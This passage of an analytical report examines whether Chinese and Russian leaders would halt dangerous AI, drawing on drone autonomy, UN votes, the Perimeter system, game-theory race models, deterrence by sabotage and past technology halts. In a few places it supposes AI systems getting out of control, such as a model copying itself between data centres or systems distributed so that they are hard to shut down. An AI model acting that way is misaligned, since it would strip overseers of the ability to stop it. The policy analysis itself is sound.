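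Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, names the Lancet and some Geran drones as other Russian weapons with this kind of AI. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, he describes a drone that can find a railway line, follow it to a train and pick out the locomotive. He expects jamming to stop working against the next generation. Less is known about whether operators can recall these drones. A drone with a control modem could receive an abort order while it stays in contact, but there are no public accounts of Russian crews practising this or of how often it works.

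Weapons like the one in Zaporizhzhia were still unusual in 2026. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people still flew the drones in Ukraine by hand, with neural networks steering only the last part of the attack, and that armies probably did not want full autonomy. One reason is that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own may make a mistake on the way and threaten friendly troops, as an expert warns in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Commanders therefore have a self-interested reason to keep an abort link where they can.

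Ukraine has also turned to autonomous weapons in response to jamming. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea, and Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Russia therefore seems to have chosen autonomy more because of jamming than because of any special disregard for human control. When a drone has no signal to jam, defenders have to block it or fool its camera. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

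This is good evidence that Russia will field a weapon nobody can recall if a recallable one would fail, but much weaker evidence about whether its leaders would shut down advanced AI. A Molniya runs a small program on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and its flight ends when it hits something or runs out of power. A leader could accept being unable to recall a Molniya and still want to shut down a model that was copying itself between data centres.

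### What China has told other governments

China's official papers on military AI mention stopping weapons more explicitly than most diplomatic texts do. In April 2018, China gave the UN weapons talks in Geneva a list of features that define a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can terminate the device once it has started. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can suspend them at any time. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and one requirement for an acceptable weapon was that it could be suspended at any time.

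These papers treat an abort mechanism as part of what makes a weapon legitimate. But the 2018 definition is very narrow if a weapon must have every feature on the list, which also includes indiscriminate effects and the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently could not be stopped, but it would probably fall outside the definition because there is no sign that it learned anything in flight. China could then support a ban on weapons that meet the definition without giving up any it is likely to build.

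Chinese officials returned to this theme in 2026. On 23 September, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that countries should develop and use military AI cautiously and responsibly. He said they should avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race and ensure that humans always hold final decision-making power, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also called for better emergency response to AI risks in general. His deputy, Sun Lei, similarly urged caution that month. On 24 November, Fu warned the Council that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

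An officer who approves a strike has exercised the final power of decision, even if the weapon then flies for an hour without a radio and nobody can abort it. China's 2021 paper was stronger on the power to abort than Fu's speech in September, because it called for suspension to be possible at any time, which requires a working link or some substitute for one.

Some of these statements are also aimed at the United States. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said weapon systems "must be put under human control" and warned of a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. His warning may have been sincere, but it required nothing of China. Defence Minister Dong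 Jun addressed a similar audience in September, when he called for shared rules and risk assessment at a Beijing forum for foreign officers and officials.

### What Chinese officers write for each other

Articles in Chinese military journals are in some ways more useful than speeches, because their authors are mostly trying to persuade other officers and defence engineers. They do not all agree. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania found writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. On that view, people would have to supervise machines instead of making each decision, and an abort order might often come too late.

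Other Chinese experts doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of the experts he read worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for the battlefield and that an enemy could attack the systems' data and networks. An officer with these worries would want ways to test a system, limit it and take over from it. These controls would be meant to help win battles, but they would need much the same engineering as controls meant for safety.

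The PLA also has a political reason to want control over its weapons. It is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its leaders treat the Party's absolute command over it as essential. A weapon that acts without orders conflicts with that principle, so it is plausible that Chinese commanders would insist on being able to stop their own systems. But the same concern could lead them to build a switch that only a few senior people can use, and those people might be hard to reach in a fast battle.

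None of these writings describes the radio in a particular Chinese drone. Doctrine can show what a government wants others to believe, what its officers debate and which promises it would be embarrassed to break. To learn whether an abort works, outsiders would need operating manuals, purchase specifications, footage of exercises or wreckage. Ukraine has plenty of Russian wreckage, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about fielded weapons is much better for Russia. China has published more about what it thinks such weapons should be like. According to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, it is unclear even which AI models the PLA uses.

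Ukrainian intelligence found that the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone was mounted on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. This suggests that China's calls for caution have not stopped Chinese components from reaching a self-targeting weapon. It does not show that Beijing approved this use, because the board is an ordinary commercial product.

### Russia in the weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Russia has often been willing to do so. In December 2021 a meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia, the United States and others opposed one, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

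The latest conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). Russia also delayed the start by demanding limits on the role of the European Union and non-governmental organisations.

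The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора* (2026) explains that Russia's main argument against a binding treaty is that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. That law forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon, but it does not require weapons to have an abort link or a person to check the target at the last moment. In its papers for the talks, Russia accepts that people should control such weapons but insists that each state should decide how. A state can then decide that choosing a target, such as a petrol station, before launch is enough control.

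In September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports. Because American delegates took part, it is hard to treat the deletion as a uniquely Russian position. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also wanted any agreement to be non-binding, so Russia stood out more for its tactics than for refusing a treaty.

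China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol, or readiness to support one. Anyone who wants rules on human control would prefer this position to Russia's. But adopting a protocol required consensus, so China could expect Russia to block a binding text and would not have to show whether it would accept limits on its own weapons.

### How China and Russia voted

Votes in the UN General Assembly are not binding, but no single country can block them, so states have to take a side or abstain. In 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on military uses of AI. The table gives each final result, from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). China's and Russia's positions come from the official UN record of the earlier votes in the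 disarmament committee.

| Subject | Final vote (for, against, abstaining) | China in committee | Russia in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | In favour | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Abstained | Against |

Both countries had voted the same way on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that Russia's delegate objected in 2023 that the resolution would undermine the expert group already working in Geneva. This objection is not very convincing, since Russia has also slowed the work in Geneva.

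The committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons. China abstained on all of them, which looks more like a decision to avoid any commitment than an objection to particular wording. Russia voted against five and abstained on the other six, and was the only country to oppose the opening paragraph.

The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI in general. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. The American delegation said the text risked centralised global control of a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution mainly asked states to study the problem and arranged three days of talks, so China gave up very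 little by supporting it.

Russia's own resolution on AI, which a different committee approved on 24 November 2026, expressly excludes military use, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). China was among the 79 countries that supported the resolution. Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russia is thus willing to discuss who benefits from AI at the UN, but resists using the UN to limit weapons.

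### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The statement is China's clearest public commitment to keeping AI out of a particular decision.

The statement is short and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not, explicitly, the systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still formally control the launch. The two governments have not settled how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*. However, the United States says Xi and Donald Trump discussed human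 control of autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026.

A year after Lima, China abstained on the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded human control and oversight of those systems, and the United States voted against it. Britain and France also voted against it, though in 2022 all three Western powers had publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch missiles. Nuclear powers often dislike having other countries set terms for their arsenals, whatever they think of the terms.

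Russia also voted against it, but does not appear to have made a promise like the one from Lima. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not address AI or what happens if the president is dead. In November 2026 Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the UN that new technologies should not replace people's critical assessment of results, according to Channel Five's *Нейросети могут убивать* (2026), a Russian television report. He was speaking about technology and conflict in general. Two days later, in his AI Journey speech, Putin warned that AI could become a powerful tool for harm in the military sphere, Interfax reports.

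### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet military planners feared that a surprise attack might kill the country's leaders and destroy their communications before anyone could order retaliation. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. The best accounts come from the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair; Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system; and David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race.

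According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership could activate Perimeter in a crisis by giving advance permission. A small crew in a deep, hardened bunker then watched for two further conditions, the loss of contact with the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three conditions held, the crew could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they sent launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet engineers tested the chain in November 1984 by having a command rocket trigger the launch of a distant missile, and Perimeter entered service early in 1985.

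Perimeter and its command rockets are known to exist, but the popular story that a computer could destroy the world without any human involvement is not well established. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, leaving the last step to the crew. Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of how much the crew had to decide, and nobody outside Russia can check them. It is also unclear how much the system has changed since. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but he did not describe how it worked. There is no good public evidence that it now runs on modern AI.

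Russian officials can use the Dead Hand's reputation to threaten adversaries. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the system in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Trump. Officials who want to frighten an adversary have little reason to correct exaggerated accounts of it.

Designers built Perimeter, like a drone that continues its attack after jamming, to work even if an enemy cut the link between people and weapons. The difference is that Soviet leaders had to activate Perimeter first and kept people in the launch process. Yarynich saw it as a safeguard because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was false, instead of launching at once.

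A government could apply the same reasoning to AI systems that run its air defences or military networks. If it expected an enemy to attack the controls, it might spread copies of the systems over many sites and let them keep working without contact with the centre. That would also make the systems harder for the government itself to shut down. Outsiders might not hear of it for years. Perimeter had been on duty for about eight years before Blair described it in an American newspaper in 1993. During that time, Soviet diplomats negotiated major arms treaties without mentioning it in public.

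## What theory predicts about using a switch under rivalry

A leader warned that an AI system may be getting out of control is in a similar position to a Soviet leader warned of incoming missiles. The warning may be false, and acting on it could do great harm. With AI, a rival may also use the shutdown to get ahead. Theory can show which beliefs would make a shutdown worthwhile for Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin, but it can't predict what either would do.

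### A simple decision model

Suppose a leader must either halt a system or let it run, and wants the lowest expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its chance). The choice depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the alarm is true.
- L is the loss if it is true and the system keeps running.
- s is the chance that the same harm comes anyway from a rival who continues.
- c is the direct cost of halting, such as lost revenue and disrupted services.
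- q is the chance that the rival continues.
- R is the cost of the position lost to a rival who continues.

If the leader lets the system run, the expected loss is pL. Halting costs c for certain and qR on average. It also leaves an expected loss of psL, because a rival may cause the harm anyway. Halting is better if pL is greater than c + qR + psL, which rearranges to:

p(1 − s)L > c + qR

The left side is the expected harm that halting prevents, and the right side is the loss from halting. Dividing the right side by (1 − s)L gives a threshold for p, the lowest chance of a true alarm at which halting is worthwhile. The table uses illustrative numbers, with L = 1000, c = 10 and R = 90.

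| Situation | q | s | Price of halting | Harm prevented if the alarm is true | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will probably stop too | 0.1 | 0 | 19 | 1000 | 1.9% |
| The rival will continue but won't cause the same harm | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1000 | 10% |
| The rival will continue and may well cause the same harm | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

A leader who expects the rival to continue needs an alarm about five times as convincing as one who expects it to stop. That threshold doubles if there is a 50% chance that the rival will cause the same disaster anyway. If the chance is 90%, the threshold reaches 100%, so even an alarm that is certain to be right would barely justify a halt.

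A low threshold also means many false alarms. A leader who halted a system whenever p reached 1.9% could stop about 50 harmless systems for every dangerous one. That is sensible if the danger is so large, but it would be hard to defend in public after repeated mistakes.

The threshold depends heavily on what is being stopped. If agents at a Chinese bank start emptying accounts, no American laboratory would cause the same harm, so s is close to zero. Stopping one service for an afternoon hardly affects a country's position, so R is close to zero too. With both at zero, the threshold in this example falls to 1%. A long pause in developing the most advanced AI is much harder to justify, because R is larger and a rival might build the same dangerous system.

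Russia's models lag so far behind that halting them would do little to prevent an American or Chinese developer from causing a disaster. Russia therefore has less reason than the United States or China to pause for the world's sake, though it has as much reason as any country to stop an accident at home.

The calculation assumes that the halt works. If it has only a 50% chance of working, every threshold doubles, and the 20% in the last row becomes 40%. A government that cannot reach all the copies of an open-weight model therefore has less reason to try, so poor capability can reduce willingness. The calculation also ignores time, though a leader could halt a system for an hour to check the alarm and then decide again. Finally, it treats q as fixed, although a rival may well react to a halt it can see. Game theory deals with this last problem.

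### How a race reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

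Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the first team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two. At the maximum, e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. Here e is the teams' enmity, and µ is how much skill matters in the race relative to cutting corners. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

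If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50% under the formulas. The leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival gives a safety level of 0.3. By this logic, a close competitor like China puts much more pressure on American developers than a distant one like Russia.

The model is less informative about shutdown than about carelessness, because its teams cannot stop. They choose only once and cannot react to one another afterwards. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but a leader who feared human extinction would presumably think it much worse.

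*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that react to each other. Each can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leading firm waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

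If two firms are equally advanced and level with safety research, pacing pays at least as well as racing when the effective annual risk of disaster is at least as large as the annual profit growth they give up by slowing down. Suppose racing together would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Pacing then gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile if racing carries an effective risk of at least about 10% a year.

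In this model transparency helps, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is compatible with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams could not use what they learned to respond to cheating. Governments can respond, so the later result is probably the better guide to an agreement between them. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that AI that has already outpaced safety stays dangerous during a pause, so a leader who fears an existing system would have to switch it off, not just stop building its successor.

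### When rivals can trust each other to stop

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped than if both raced. A stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if they trust the other to do the same, and will otherwise settle for a rabbit.

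*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives an exact condition that separates the two games. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both incur a shared loss from the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating alone is greater than this loss, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if the gain is smaller.

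Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. If both countries move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 80%, which raises its expected prize from 60 to 84, a gain of 24. The table shows one country's payoffs for two illustrative levels of shared cost.

| Choices | Shared cost 15 | Shared cost 40 |
|---|---|---|
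| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 69 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 21 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 20 |

With a shared cost of 15, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, since 69 beats 60 and 45 beats 21. With a cost of 40, it does better to hold back if its rival does, because 60 beats 44. But if the rival accelerates, it does better to accelerate too, because 20 beats −4. Holding back is therefore better only if the country thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could provide this confidence, but with a cost of 15, cheating would still be attractive.

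In this model, a country that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because the rival's acceleration imposes the full harm on both. This is the same as setting s to 1 in the decision model, which is a strong assumption. If each country's AI adds its own danger, even a halt by one country prevents some harm.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how dangerous AI would have to be for mutual restraint to hold. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. A side that builds alone wins if it keeps control of the AI and suffers a disaster if it does not. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country has no reason to break a mutual pause once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If the disaster is only as bad as winning is good, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

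The same technology could produce either game, because the payoffs depend on what leaders value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a more distant one, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma and each side cuts safety to the minimum. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman think such reasoning is inconsistent for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it just as much. They conclude that informed, rational states would race only if they expected others to.

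Katzke and Futerman's logic is right, but their conclusion holds only if leaders believe in both dangers equally. A leader could think that superintelligence would win a war and also that his own engineers would keep it under control. In late 2025, the state-affiliated Chinese think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, which put it closer to the first column of the table than to the second.

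Being behind also changes a state's incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that can each race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or pause to make it as safe as possible. It finds four possible "worlds". In the first, each state pauses whatever the other does. In the second, both race. In the third, both pause if they trust each other. In the fourth, the leading state pauses, but the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

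Their formulas imply that the laggard is much harder to persuade to pause. In a winner-takes-all race where the technology is fairly predictable (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in their notation), two equally advanced states can sustain a mutual pause if they think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning an equal race, it will gladly join a mutual pause regardless of how bad it thinks losing control would be. The laggard will join only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. China is not that far behind the United States, but the same effect should make its leaders somewhat more reluctant to pause than American leaders with identical fears.

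Experimental evidence also supports this prediction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe play was always more tempting in a single round, but the risks accumulated. By the game's formulas, two players who were always unsafe did worse than two who were always safe once the maximum risk exceeded about 13%. The paper reports that falling behind still drove players to be unsafe. This is only modest support, because the game was idealised and a government has more time and advisers than a player.

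Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Most of their evidence is Western, including polls of Americans and the creation of British and American safety institutes. The main exception is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which China signed but Russia did not. They treat each state as a single rational actor and acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics.

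Cooperation may become harder as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, and steady development can earn more than acceleration until it does. Suppose the shared cost is the lower one in the table and steady development earns one extra unit in each round without AGI. Two countries that each pick one strategy and stick to it can then sustain restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 10%. Above that, the prize for getting there first outweighs the gains from steady development. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including cumulative catastrophic risks in a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

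The incentive to break an agreement also depends on its design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much a country would improve its chance of winning by breaking one first. An agreement that only lets each side check on the other may be easy to leave suddenly. Controls built into the chips could make leaving slower, but only if both governments trusted the hardware, which is a demanding condition.

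### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain rivals who do not trust each other, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. The methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

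A credible threat of this kind would lower both q and s in the decision model. A Chinese leader who could prevent an American project from racing ahead would lose less by halting a Chinese one. The threat could also influence a country that did not want to halt, since a rival might halt its project by force. Russia could take part even though its AI is weak, because sabotage requires hackers or missiles, not a leading AI laboratory.

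States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It points out that mutual deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. In the historical examples, one side mostly attacked and the other mostly defended, so they don't show that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace.

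Most critics focus on visibility. A missile launch is obvious, but a training run for a dangerous AI system may look much like one for an ordinary system. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot reliably observe one another's progress towards superintelligence. Deterrence fails if they miss a dangerous project, and they may attack needlessly if they wrongly think they have found one.

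MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal lacks clear red lines that anyone could monitor, and doubts that the threats would be credible. A government would have to risk war over a system that did not yet exist and might never work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that victims could tell who had attacked them or be sure of retaliating. Nuclear deterrence had fewer of these problems, because leaders knew what would count as an attack and could expect a response.

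Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance and cyberdefence could also make milder, covert sabotage infeasible. The only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would be far more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and that the sensible course is to make them more stable. This is a good answer to people who think the threats could be avoided, but a weaker one to Wildeford, who questions whether they would produce a stable balance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead suggests mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience so that a rival's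 progress is less frightening.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, distrust the comparison with nuclear weapons in their 2025 journal article *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They argue that nuclear rivals knew what they were competing over and what they had to avoid, whereas AI risks are scattered and hard to foresee, and the great powers have not agreed on which outcomes they must avoid. They call this "common ignorance", since neither regulators nor anyone else can accurately predict the risks.

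Their argument is more encouraging for R. They stress that a technology changes the balance of power by spreading through an economy, and that electricity took about 50 years to increase productivity growth. If AI is similar, a country could halt its most advanced system for a few months without losing much. A leader who shared this view would stop more readily than one who believed in a single race to superintelligence. But the same article opposes strict controls modelled on nuclear technology, which it says would slow AI's spread and hold back innovation.

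### Whether autocracies would decide differently

Autocracy probably has more effect on whether a leader hears about a dangerous system in time than on what the leader then decides. The most common argument in its favour is that Xi or Putin could order a halt quickly, without waiting for a legislature or fearing that a court would block it. This is a real advantage in a long dispute with a powerful company, but a smaller one in an emergency, because democratic governments can also act quickly, as the United States did in June 2026 when its order took two Anthropic models offline.

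A ruling party also has a selfish reason to fear AI it cannot control. Such a system could organise people, spread information or command weapons without the party's permission. Katzke and Futerman point out that even a controllable superintelligence would give enormous domestic power to whoever controlled it. A Chinese leader might therefore fear an ambitious founder or general as much as the AI itself. An American president has some of the same worries but usually has less to lose, since former presidents can live comfortably, unlike many deposed autocrats.

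However, losing the race could also threaten the regime. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as hoping that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991". A Russian leader would associate that year with the collapse of the Soviet Union. If an autocrat's fear for the regime doubles both L and R in the decision model, the threshold falls only from 10% to 9.5%, assuming the rival is certain to continue and s is zero. Fear of losing power makes an autocrat more willing to halt only if the AI seems a greater threat than the foreign rival.

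Autocracies are at a clearer disadvantage in getting bad news to the top, as China's SARS epidemic of 2003 showed. In January, experts in Guangdong province reported on an unusual pneumonia. The report was top secret, and for about three days nobody authorized to open it was available, according to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang. In early April, the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital had 60. On 20 April the authorities raised the city's official count from 37 to 339, and the leadership removed the minister and Beijing's mayor. Within days the city had closed its schools, and it built a hospital for 1,000 patients in about a week.

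China's leaders acted quickly once they accepted the problem, but by then they had lost months. A similar delay could be disastrous with AI agents, which can do a lot of damage in three days. An AI incident would leave computer logs, which may be easier to check than scattered reports from hospitals, but somebody would still have to send them to a person who can order a halt.

Officials may hold back such reports because they fear blame for a false alarm. Suppose an official loses 1 for raising a false alarm and 4 for hiding a true one. The official then benefits from reporting only if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being true. A leader may be willing to halt at 1.9%, but will never hear about alarms between 1.9% and 20%. If the official has only a 50% chance of being caught hiding a true alarm, the reporting threshold rises to 33%. If the official is sure to be caught, cutting the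 penalty for an honest false alarm to a tenth would lower the threshold to about 2.4%.

Democracies have this problem too. In 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about it. A company engineer in any country may hesitate to stop a model that earns millions of dollars a day. But in democracies, journalists, courts and opposition politicians give bad news more ways to get out and make it harder to hide afterwards. This advantage is smaller at a secretive AI laboratory, because outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about.

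Elections give democracies a different weakness. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration competes for power every four years and may favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interests. A president might delay a costly halt until after a vote. Xi and Putin do not face competitive elections, though both want economic growth and would dislike the disruption from a halt.

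The countries differ more in the danger that a domestic rival might seize the switch, which is probably greatest in Russia. In June 2023, fighters from the Wagner mercenary group took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and marched towards Moscow. A central switch that could disable Russia's military or financial AI would be valuable to mutineers like these. Restricting the switch to a few loyal people, or requiring several of them to agree, would make it harder to seize but slower to use.

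## Cases in which the two governments halted a technology

Past halts are better evidence of leaders' willingness to stop a technology than their statements are, because someone had to give the order and accept the consequences. Both governments have stopped technologies that many people used or wanted, sometimes within days. But in almost every known case, stopping did not give a rival anything the leaders themselves wanted, which limits what these cases can show about AI.

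### Chatbot features during university entrance exams

Every June, millions of Chinese school-leavers sit the gaokao, the exam that largely decides which university they attend. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao restricted photo recognition during exam hours on 7–10 June 2025 so that candidates could not photograph a question and ask for the answer. Alibaba's Tongyi app stopped solving photographed problems but still recognised other images, and Doubao rejected exam questions but could still identify a landscape, according to City News Service's *AI platforms to restrict exam assistance features during gaokao*. DeepSeek had similar restrictions.

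On 29 May 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the major AI platforms would again apply special controls during the exam, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses*. Press accounts describe the companies acting together but do not name an official order. A regulator or the education authorities probably asked for the controls, because fierce competitors are unlikely to have settled on the same hours and features by themselves.

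This is the only one of the cases that involves leading AI models. It shows that Chinese developers can all withdraw a function at the same time, which would help in an emergency that required restricting online services. But they knew the date months ahead and turned off only one feature while the models kept running. Anyone who had downloaded a copy of Qwen could still use it. The shutdown also did little harm. Some university students lost features they used for homework for a few hours, and foreign developers gained no advantage.

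Chinese companies have also closed AI products for good because of new rules. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen let users create assistants, such as tutors or companions, with distinct personalities. Both companies decided to shut these features down before rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. Doubao users had until 15 October before their data became unrecoverable. The companies gave up popular features, but the underlying models again stayed in use.

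### Nuclear approvals after Fukushima

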